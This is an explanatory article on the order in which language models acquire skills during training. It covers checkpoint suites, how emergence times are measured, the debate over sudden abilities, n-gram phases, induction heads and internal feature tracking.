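# The order in which language models learn skills during training

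## What does it mean for a model to learn one skill before another?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on trillions of words, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. For most of training, the text is shuffled, with recipes, court opinions and computer code side by side, rather than arranged to teach grammar before arithmetic. Even so, copies of the model saved at different points in training differ in what they can do. An early copy may turn a verb into its -ing form but fail at a sum that a later copy gets right. Researchers study which abilities come first, whether the order is the same across models, and what causes it.

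### How training works

A program first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it did. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all N positions:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

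If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that position adds about 0.69 to the sum. If it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the position adds about 4.6. The loss averages these values over every kind of prediction, from the spelling of common words to the dates of obscure treaties, so its smooth downward curve doesn't show which skills the model has learned.

In one training step, the computer takes a batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little. The learning rate sets how far they move, and it usually changes over the run. For OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes raising the learning rate from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, then slowly lowering it towards a tenth of the peak.

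Training steps are a poor measure for comparing models because batch sizes differ. Each step covers about 4.2 million tokens for the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size) and twice as many for the one with 13 billion. After 10,000 steps, the smaller model has trained on about 42 billion tokens and the larger on about 84 billion. Most comparisons between models therefore use the number of tokens trained on.

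Two training runs with the same text, design and settings can still turn out differently, because each starts from random weights and receives its data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small models at five sizes, with nine new seeds for each size, to see how much the seed matters. Without such repeats, a researcher who finds that a model learned skill A before skill B in one run cannot rule out that the order was due to chance.

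Training also has phases. Pretraining comes first, uses mostly web text, and took at least 90% of the computation for OLMo 2. Mid-training is shorter and uses more selected material. The OLMo 2 team added synthetic mathematics problems in this phase because the model was still weak at them. The newer Olmo 3 has a further phase that trains the model to handle long documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion of long documents, depending on the model's size. The last phase, post-training, turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct solutions.

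### Checkpoints, and who publishes them

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers save checkpoints so that if a long run crashes, they can resume from a point close to the crash. Researchers can also load a checkpoint and test it like a finished model. Testing a series of checkpoints from the same run shows what the model could do when each one was saved.

Most research on learning order uses a few public sets of model checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* set for this purpose, training models of eight sizes on each of two versions of one text collection. The LLM360 project released checkpoints for Amber and CrystalCoder (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023, *LLM360*) and later for the much larger K2 Diamond (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *LLM360 K2*). Ai2 publishes checkpoints for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

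| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 for each of 16 models |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | 154 per run, about 7,000 new ones in all |
| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 360 |
| CrystalCoder | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143 |
| K2 Diamond | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 140 |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4 to 6.6 trillion | "thousands" across the family |
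| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | about 6 trillion | all intermediate checkpoints, from every stage |

The spacing of checkpoints matters at least as much as their number. Pythia has checkpoints at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because, in the Pythia-type models of van der Wal and colleagues, answers stop being random at around step 1,000, and a first phase of fast learning lasts until about step 10,000.

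According to Ai2's *OLMo* repository, OLMo 2 has a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, which would come to roughly 1,900 for the 1-billion model, 930 for the 7-billion and 600 for the 13-billion. The 1-billion model seems to have had fewer early checkpoints. Ai2 later reran the start of its training and saved a copy every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, but Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as present in both the old set and the new one. If the old set had nothing between those steps, its first gap, from step 0 to step 10,000, covers the whole period in which the Pythia models learned so much. The rerun began from the same weights but did not reproduce the original exactly, because the hardware and software of large training runs are not fully deterministic.

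Storage is another limit. The K2 Diamond team saved 360 numbered checkpoints from the first stage of training and uploaded 120 of them, each larger than 100 gigabytes.

No suite is best for everything. All Pythia models of a given data version read the same text in the same order, so differences between the small and large ones are unlikely to come from the data. But Pythia is old. Liu, Qiao and colleagues objected as early as 2023 that its 300 billion training tokens and lack of separate training stages no longer matched current practice, and their 7-billion-parameter Amber outscored the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on public tests. OLMo 2 is closer to current practice, but its models differ in batch size, learning rate and amount of training text as well as in size. In 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced a newer set for studying how models learn, with five models between 275 million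 and 2.7 billion parameters.

The leading commercial models are missing from the table because their developers publish no checkpoints. OpenAI and Anthropic do not even offer their finished models for download, as Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* noted in September 2026. That report covered an exception, K2 Horizon, a set of six models of up to 375 billion parameters released with intermediate checkpoints. Other developers, including some Chinese companies, release the final weights but little information about training. The K2 Team (2025) complains in *K2-V2* that the training dynamics of frontier models have increasingly become "black boxes". Outsiders therefore learn about the order of learning from open models, mostly rather small ones, and have to guess how far the findings apply to the strongest systems.

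### "Run", "running", "RUNNING"

"Skill" is a vague term, so saying when a model learned one requires a specific test. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 small tests for *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* and ran them on checkpoints of nine models from the Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo families. In one test, the model must turn "run" into "running". In another, it must put a word in capitals. These are component skills, and a third test combines them into a composite skill, turning "run" into "RUNNING". The model sees a few solved examples in its prompt, followed by a new word. Only an exact match counts, so "running" or "RUN" would be marked wrong on the third test.

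The emergence time of a skill is the first checkpoint at which the model passes a stated score on its test. Here is a run with invented numbers:

| Tokens read | Upper-casing | -ing form | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 84% | 52% | 3% |
| 40 billion | 93% | 81% | 24% |
| 60 billion | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| 80 billion | 96% | 90% | 82% |

With a pass mark of 80%, upper-casing emerges at 20 billion tokens, the -ing form at 40 billion and the composite at 80 billion. In this field, "learned before" means only that one skill reaches the pass mark earlier than another. The score doesn't have to jump suddenly or stay high afterwards, and in this table the composite climbs steadily from 3% to 82%. The order depends on the pass mark, and at 50% the two component skills would tie at the first checkpoint. If the composite ("RUNNING") had passed at 20 billion tokens, before the -ing form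 ("running"), that would be an inversion, which is when a composite skill emerges before one of its components.

An inversion, in which a model learns a composite task before its components, is possible because the components are steps in the design of the test, and the model may not follow them. Liu, Sun and colleagues say they make no claim about what happens inside the model. A model might learn to write "RUNNING" from the many all-caps headlines and warning signs on the web, without ever forming "running" and converting it to capitals.

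### Order within a run and order across releases

People often say that language models learned to write fluently before they learned to do mathematics. This claim can mean two things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

It can be about a single run. Liu, Qiao and colleagues put all 360 checkpoints of Amber through the same four tests. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, rose throughout, and so did scores on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the score fell at first and only then began to climb. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it seemed to go down as training went on. Here the design, data and settings stay as they were and the only thing that moves is how far training has got. (Mid-training makes this less tidy. The final 7-billion OLMo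 2 is an average of three separate mid-training runs with different data orders, so it is not a later moment of any one of them.)

A claim that one skill came before another can also be about successive products. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for two generations of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the older model scored 85.8 and the newer one 93.8. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 49.2 and 96.2. With a pass mark of 80, instruction-following came first and mathematics came one generation later.

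But Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 from scratch rather than continuing to train OLMo 2. It used new data that included written-out reasoning even before post-training, and it taught the newer model to reason at length before answering. Any of these changes may explain the jump in mathematics, and we can't tell from the two scores which skill appeared first in either run. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 37.2 for OLMo 2 to 30.9 for Olmo 3.1.

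The order in which skills appear in releases also depends a good deal on what developers choose to work on. Walsh and colleagues say that the version before OLMo 2 aimed at better scores on key tests such as MMLU, and that for OLMo 2 they made synthetic data specifically to fix its mathematics. For commercial models, though, outsiders can observe only the order of releases, and public claims about what AI learned first nearly always rest on it.

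### Why the order matters

Suppose a developer wants advance warning that a model in training may become able to help with a serious cyberattack. One idea is to use a precursor task, an easier test that is meant to warn, when the model passes it, that the dangerous skill may follow. This works only if the model learns the easier skill first, and early enough for someone to act. The developer gets no notice if both skills appear at the same checkpoint or if the dangerous one appears first. A company that tests its own checkpoints relies on the order in which skills appear within a training run, while an outside evaluator who sees only finished models relies on the order across releases.

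How far anyone can trust such a warning depends on what sets the order, and there are three main candidates. A model may learn earliest whatever it needs most often to predict its training text. Skills may also depend on one another, so that a composite skill can be learned only after its components. And the order may come from the data schedule, since a model can hardly learn from data it has not yet been trained on. In that last case, a developer who relied on a precursor task could lose the warning by moving one dataset forward.

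## How is the moment a skill appears measured?

The emergence time of a skill depends on the score threshold used to decide that a model has learned it. An absolute threshold is the same for all models, such as 50% of answers right. A relative threshold is a fraction of the model's own best score on the task. The two kinds of threshold can put a pair of skills in opposite orders, even when applied to the same scores.

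### One set of scores, two orders

Suppose we test a large model and a small one on two skills. Skill A is putting a word in capitals, and skill B is translating a word into French. The scores are invented.

| Tokens read | Large model, A | Large model, B | Small model, A | Small model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 55% | 30% | 35% | 5% |
| 40 billion | 70% | 48% | 58% | 15% |
| 60 billion | 85% | 52% | 62% | 35% |
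| 80 billion | 98% | 54% | 64% | 52% |

With an absolute threshold of 50%, both models learn A before B. The large model reaches the threshold on A at 20 billion tokens and on B at 60 billion, and the small one reaches it at 40 and 80 billion.

If the pass mark is instead 80% of each model's best score on each task, the large model passes B before A. Its best score on A is 98%, so it needs 78.4%, which it reaches at 60 billion tokens. Its best score on B, the French task, is 54%, so it needs 43.2%, which it reaches at 40 billion. In the small model, the pass marks are 51.2% for A and 41.6% for B, and A still comes first, at 40 billion tokens against 80 billion.

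The order was the same in both models and now it differs, though no score has changed. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that the order also varies much more between real models under relative thresholds. They suspect that weak models are the reason. A model whose best score on a task is 4% passes the relative threshold at 3.2%, when it can hardly do the task.

Researchers also can't apply a relative threshold until the run ends, because they don't know the model's best score before then. With an absolute threshold, a skill that never reaches the mark has no emergence time. Liu, Sun and colleagues treat all such skills as tied at the end of the run. The absolute threshold is still the better measure of when a model can do something.

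### Scoring, test length and checkpoint spacing

Exact match is harder on long answers than on short ones. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.8, it scores 80% on one-token answers but only 33% on five-token answers. Scoring 80% on five-token answers requires p of about 0.96. Two skills that improve at the same rate per token can therefore emerge at very different points in training if their answers differ in length. This effect may delay some composite skills. For example, one of the tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues turns "run" into "GNINNUR", and unusual strings like this tend to take more tokens than ordinary words.

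Partial credit avoids the problem. Token edit distance, for example, counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. With five tokens and p = 0.8, the distance is about one on average, and it falls steadily as p rises. But a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and of little use to someone who needs the answer.

Short tests are easy to pass by luck. The tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues have between 5 and 1,000 items, and some of their logic tests have 12 true-or-false questions. A model that guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting at least 10 of the 12 right, which passes the 80% threshold. A skill's emergence time is set by the first checkpoint at which the model passes, and a model that guessed afresh at each of 20 checkpoints would have a 32% chance of passing at least once. They also tried a 50% threshold, which is the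 average score from guessing on such questions. To guard against lucky passes, they ran another version of the analysis in which a model had to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. A short test can also make a skill appear to emerge late, because with five items a model has to get everything right to score above 80%.

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely researchers can date a skill. Liu, Sun and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, spread over as much as a trillion tokens. Skills that a model learns between the same two checkpoints appear to emerge together, even if it learned one of them billions of tokens earlier. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), an OLMo 2 model could not copy repeated random sequences after 1 billion training tokens but could after 21 billion, and it could have learned to at any point in between.

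A binary search can find when a skill appears with few tests, even if there are many checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes such a search through the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model. It starts in the middle of the run, moves to the earlier half if the model succeeds or the later half if it fails, and keeps halving the range in this way, which takes about eight tests. The estimate is the midpoint between the last failure and the first success. This works only if the model keeps a skill once it has learned it, which the paper confirms for its own tasks.

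### Knowing the answer but not the format

A model may be able to do a task before it can answer in the required form. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed how much this can matter on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. They took a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating the training 80 times for each mixture with different random weights.

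When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0%, well below guessing, because the models did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or better. We can therefore infer little about what a model knows from a score near zero on such a test, and the time at which a skill seems to emerge on MMLU may partly depend on when the model learned to give valid multiple-choice answers.

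The prompt can also affect when a skill seems to appear. Many tests show a few solved examples first, and the model must work out the task from them, which researchers call in-context learning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that supposedly new abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If that is right, a test with solved examples may measure when the model learned to use examples as much as when it learned the skill itself. Results from different prompts shouldn't go into one ranking of when skills appear.

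### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Their definition concerns model size rather than progress through training. On some tests, scores stayed near chance across several model sizes and then rose sharply. This raised safety concerns because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

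Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. Exact match requires all n tokens of an answer to be right. If the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the score is roughly pⁿ, which stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. They scored the same answers from GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. The longer answers showed a jump under exact match but steady progress under token edit distance, which gives partial credit. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance under exact match. They also found that over 92% of the abilities reported as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. This figure is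 weaker evidence because it doesn't account for how common those two kinds of scoring were among the tests.

Later work found that some skills still appeared late under better scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose from the beginning. On the other four, which were exams and mathematics problems, scores in all three models stayed at the guessing level until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the delay remained when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right option.

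The Brier score complicates this result because it had already begun to improve before the loss reached 2.2. It adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average score of 1.5. Spreading the probability evenly lowers the score to 0.75 without making the model any better at picking the right answer. Their objection seems right, but they found a late start followed by a gradual climb rather than a sudden jump.

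Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that makes both sides partly right. They trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the groups stayed separate under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size might get a failed run at one size and a successful run at the next, and the graph would show a jump.

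*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, says that scoring explains only some of the reported jumps, while others show up in continuous scores and in the models' internals. According to the review, it is still an open question which of those other jumps reflect a real change of mechanism.

Most of this dispute concerns jumps between model sizes, which need not be jumps during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) looked at tasks on which larger models suddenly did better and found that models learned them gradually during training. When a score takes half the run to climb, the researcher's choice of pass mark can decide which of two skills came first. If the score instead goes from 10% to 90% between two neighbouring checkpoints, any pass mark in that range gives the same emergence time.

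### Jumps that disappear in the average loss

A loss curve can look smooth even when a model learns many skills suddenly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at different moments, and each lowers the average loss by 0.001 in a single jump. The curve then has 1,000 tiny steps and looks like a slope.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps without choosing the skills in advance. Following the loss on each token separately is only a partial solution, because the prediction of one token can depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. Their method, POLCA, also divides each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. A direction here means a fixed combination of changes to all the weights at once. The method has four steps:

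1. Find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at a series of checkpoints, and discard those along which the average loss rises over training.
2. For each token and direction, estimate how much the movement of the weights between two checkpoints changed the loss.
3. Add up these changes over time, so that each token has a separate curve for each direction.
4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

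The estimate in the second step is

change in loss ≈ g·d + ½·h·d²

where d is the distance that the weights moved in that direction, g is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and h is its curvature. Computing h separately for every token would cost too much, so they approximate it from the average curvature.

The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, which includes learning to carry a 1 to the next column. When tokens were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit in the answer, and at most 51.4% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, the highest share was 97.3%. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the curve sped up most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already flattened. None of the groups from ordinary loss showed these hidden breakthroughs.

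Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and kept 26 directions. In 22 of these, at least one group had a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, the loss fell while it rose for others, and these changes partly cancel out in an average. Along one direction, for example, the loss on phrases that rename a noun changed in the opposite way to the loss on similar-looking items in lists. The English results are less certain than the arithmetic ones, because the researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking at the groups, whereas they knew beforehand which tokens in the sums involved a carry.

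A hidden breakthrough differs from an emergence time because the ordinary loss on the same tokens can stay smooth, so the model's answers may not change abruptly at that moment. The method is also hard to use on large models. The addition experiment used measurements from every 20 training steps, whereas most of the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

### Fine-tuning a checkpoint to find a skill early

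Prompting can miss a skill that a model has almost learned. Researchers can also look for the skill by fine-tuning, which means briefly training a copy of the checkpoint on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of fine-tuned copies began to improve at checkpoints where prompting still gave scores near chance. With more fine-tuning examples, scores began to improve at even earlier checkpoints.

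Snell and colleagues turned this into a forecast. They describe a score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss and B is the score before any improvement. E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A sets how fast it rises. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Researchers fit the curve's parameters, k, α and C, to the results for different numbers of examples, D. They then extend the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which prompting alone should start to work.

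Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, Snell and colleagues predicted the point at which a skill appears to within 0.1 of the true loss on all four of their tests. To see how early they could make a forecast, they left out the later checkpoints. On MMLU, the forecast still worked when the first model to show the skill needed 4.3 times as much computation as the best model they had used. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 for a test of common sense. One GSM8K forecast narrowly failed, although the ones on either side of it succeeded. These ranges are short compared with the OpenAI forecasts they cite, which reached 1,000 times as much computation but covered skills that had already begun to improve.

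Gains from fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. Some of the gain is trivial, since a model that always gives the most common training answer scores 2.6% on GSM8K. The rest may come from bringing out a skill the model already had or from teaching it the skill, and Snell and colleagues could not tell which. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning works mainly by strengthening mechanisms the model already has. If this is generally true, success after a little fine-tuning is a good sign that the checkpoint had most of the skill.

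Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a task combines many skills, as it does for agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests such abilities in pretraining checkpoints directly, on repairs to real software. Its ranking of models stayed the same after they all received the same light fine-tuning. This supports using the test to compare models, but it doesn't show whether two skills keep their order within one run. Fine-tuning makes a skill appear earlier by an amount that depends on the number of examples, so a researcher with many examples for one task and few for another could reverse the order.

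## What do language models learn first, and what comes later?

A language model starts with random weights and gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its loss is about 10.8, the negative natural logarithm of 1/50,000. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that small Pythia models stay close to this state until about step 16, perhaps because the learning rate is still very low.

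The models first learn how common each token is. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions come to match the frequencies of tokens in the training text, regardless of the preceding words. A model at this stage gives "the" the same high probability after "in" as after another "the". The models begin to use context only after step 256, which is about half a billion tokens into the run, or 0.2% of the way through.

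### Longer and longer word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words in a row. "The" is a unigram, "of the" is a bigram and "one of the most important" is a 5-gram. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting such sequences in a text. For a bigram model, the probability of "York" after "New" is

p(York | New) = count("New York") / count("New")

A unigram model ignores context and uses only word frequency. A 5-gram model uses the four preceding words, but most five-word sequences never occur even in a huge text, so it often falls back on shorter sequences.

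In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured how closely language models' predictions match n-gram probabilities at each point in training. They tested 1,418 checkpoints on more than 110,000 words, each in a sentence that did not occur in the training data. In all the models, the match with unigram probabilities peaked first, then the match with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the predictions moved towards longer n-grams, they moved away from shorter ones, and they moved further in large models than in small ones.

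Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the models' probabilities from three simple quantities at once:

log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log(unigram probability) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity

The third quantity is how close the word is in meaning to its context. A separate program, fastText, gives each word a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. The score measures how similar the word's list is to the average of the context words' lists. After "The surgeon drove to the", "hospital" would score higher than "orchard".

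The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show what the predictions depend on at each checkpoint. In the first phase, b₁ rises steeply, so the predictions depend mostly on word frequency. In the second phase, b₁ falls and b₂ rises, and in the third phase both level off. Similarity starts to affect the predictions early and continues to do so for the rest of training.

In the paper, the share of variance in the models' predictions explained by these three quantities peaks at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The peak comes when word frequency has its strongest influence and the model has learned little else. The share then drops sharply, though it stays at 50% or more even for the largest models. The largest Pythia models begin to beat the smaller ones on standard tests during the last phase, when the three quantities explain less of their behaviour.

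A close match with 5-gram counts doesn't show that a model stores tables of n-grams, because any good predictor of English will often agree with those counts. The models do seem to have a lasting bias toward common words, since even late in training they give these words more probability than the 5-gram counts would suggest.

### How induction heads copy from the prompt

N-gram statistics describe the training text, so they are little help with a name that is in the prompt but not in the training text. To predict that name when it comes up again, a model has to use the prompt itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to a pair of components that forms early in training.

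These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then combines their information according to those weights.

Suppose a story begins "Mira Voss opened the letter", and later the word "Mira" comes up again. For simplicity, treat each name as one token. The model can predict "Voss" in three steps:

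1. A head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Voss" now contains the information that "Mira" came just before.
2. At the second "Mira", a head in a later layer searches for positions that contain the information "preceded by Mira". It finds "Voss".
3. The same head raises the probability of "Voss" as the next token.

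The second head is the induction head. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. This works for any A and B, even in a random sequence of tokens that never occurred in training, and Olsson and colleagues use such sequences to test for induction heads.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training. It measured how much a model learns from its prompt by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Fehlauer and colleagues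 found similar timing in Pythia models, where learning from the prompt began to improve at around step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens.

The new ability also makes some predictions worse. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursley" after it had already appeared. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

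Olsson and colleagues have good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models' ability to learn from their prompts. A model with one layer can't form the pair of heads needed for induction, and it never learns much from its prompt. When they changed the design so that a single head could use the preceding token too, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers took away almost all of the ability.

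The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove the induction heads from their largest models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for each. A more general ability, such as combining the work of different layers, could have developed in the same period and produced both the induction heads and other ways of using the prompt.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies small transformers that learned to label items from examples in the prompt. The loss fell suddenly when induction heads formed in the second layer. Earlier in training, heads in the first layer had helped to lower the loss directly. By the end, the model had replaced this early method with a better one, and cutting the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

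Until induction heads form, a model will probably fail any test that relies on solved examples in the prompt, such as the 91 tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues.

### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Researchers usually have to know what to look for before they can find stages like these. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find them from the shape of the loss alone. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text.

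We can picture all possible settings of a model's weights as a landscape in which height is the loss. Near a low point, some changes to the weights raise the loss and others make no difference. The more changes make no difference, the more degenerate the landscape is at that point. The local learning coefficient, λ, is lower where the landscape is more degenerate. It can also measure complexity, since a model with a low λ needs fewer of its weights to have precise values.

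The definition uses V(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is another number that depends on the geometry. In simple cases m is 1 and the last factor disappears, so λ is just the rate at which the volume shrinks.

Suppose a model has only two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the landscape is a round bowl. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight makes no difference and the landscape is a trough. The settings then form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by only a factor of 10.

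Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead let the weights move randomly around a checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and recorded how much the loss rose on average:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training samples in the calculation, and β sets how strongly the random movement is biased towards low loss. If most small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, the estimate λ̂ is low.

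They plotted λ̂ over training and drew a boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened. Then they checked what the model learned between the boundaries.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned to predict from bigrams |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four words, and began to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
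| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and it began to learn from its prompt |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

This is the same order as in the larger models, and it appeared within a single run. The heads that later formed the induction pair began to work together in the second stage, before the model's answers or the heads' attention patterns measurably changed.

Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in λ̂ coincide with changes in the model. The word "Drives" in their title implies a causal link, which the experiments don't establish, and they call for work that could. The paper also appears under a title with "and" in place of "Drives". The estimates were stable, but in theory λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in the middle of training usually hasn't reached.

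Model size also limits these findings. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the induction heads again across four seeds, and also used a model with 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, which could make the boundaries harder to see.

### Tracking features inside larger models

Researchers can also look at what a model represents internally. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the text, such as plural nouns. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

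The researchers trained a second network, called a crosscoder, on the activity of one middle layer at 32 checkpoints. At each token, the crosscoder describes that activity as a sum of a few features. Each feature responds to the same text at every checkpoint, but its strength can vary. If a feature's strength is near zero at step 500 and high at step 5,000, the feature formed between those steps.

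Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Before that, the loss fell quickly towards the lowest value a model can reach using only unigrams and bigrams. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a phase of learning statistics followed by a phase of learning features.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for induction mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order agrees with the work on induction heads, but step 10,000 is well after step 2,000, when the smaller Pythia models began to learn from their prompts. The later step comes from tracking features in a single layer of a large model, and the earlier one from tracking the predictions of small models, so we can compare the order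 between such studies more safely than the exact timing.

Ge and colleagues also studied grammar in the 160-million-parameter model. To continue "The teachers near the desk", the model has to choose "are" even though the nearest noun, "desk", is singular. Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the skill. Three of the features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model changed how it did the task while continuing to do it.

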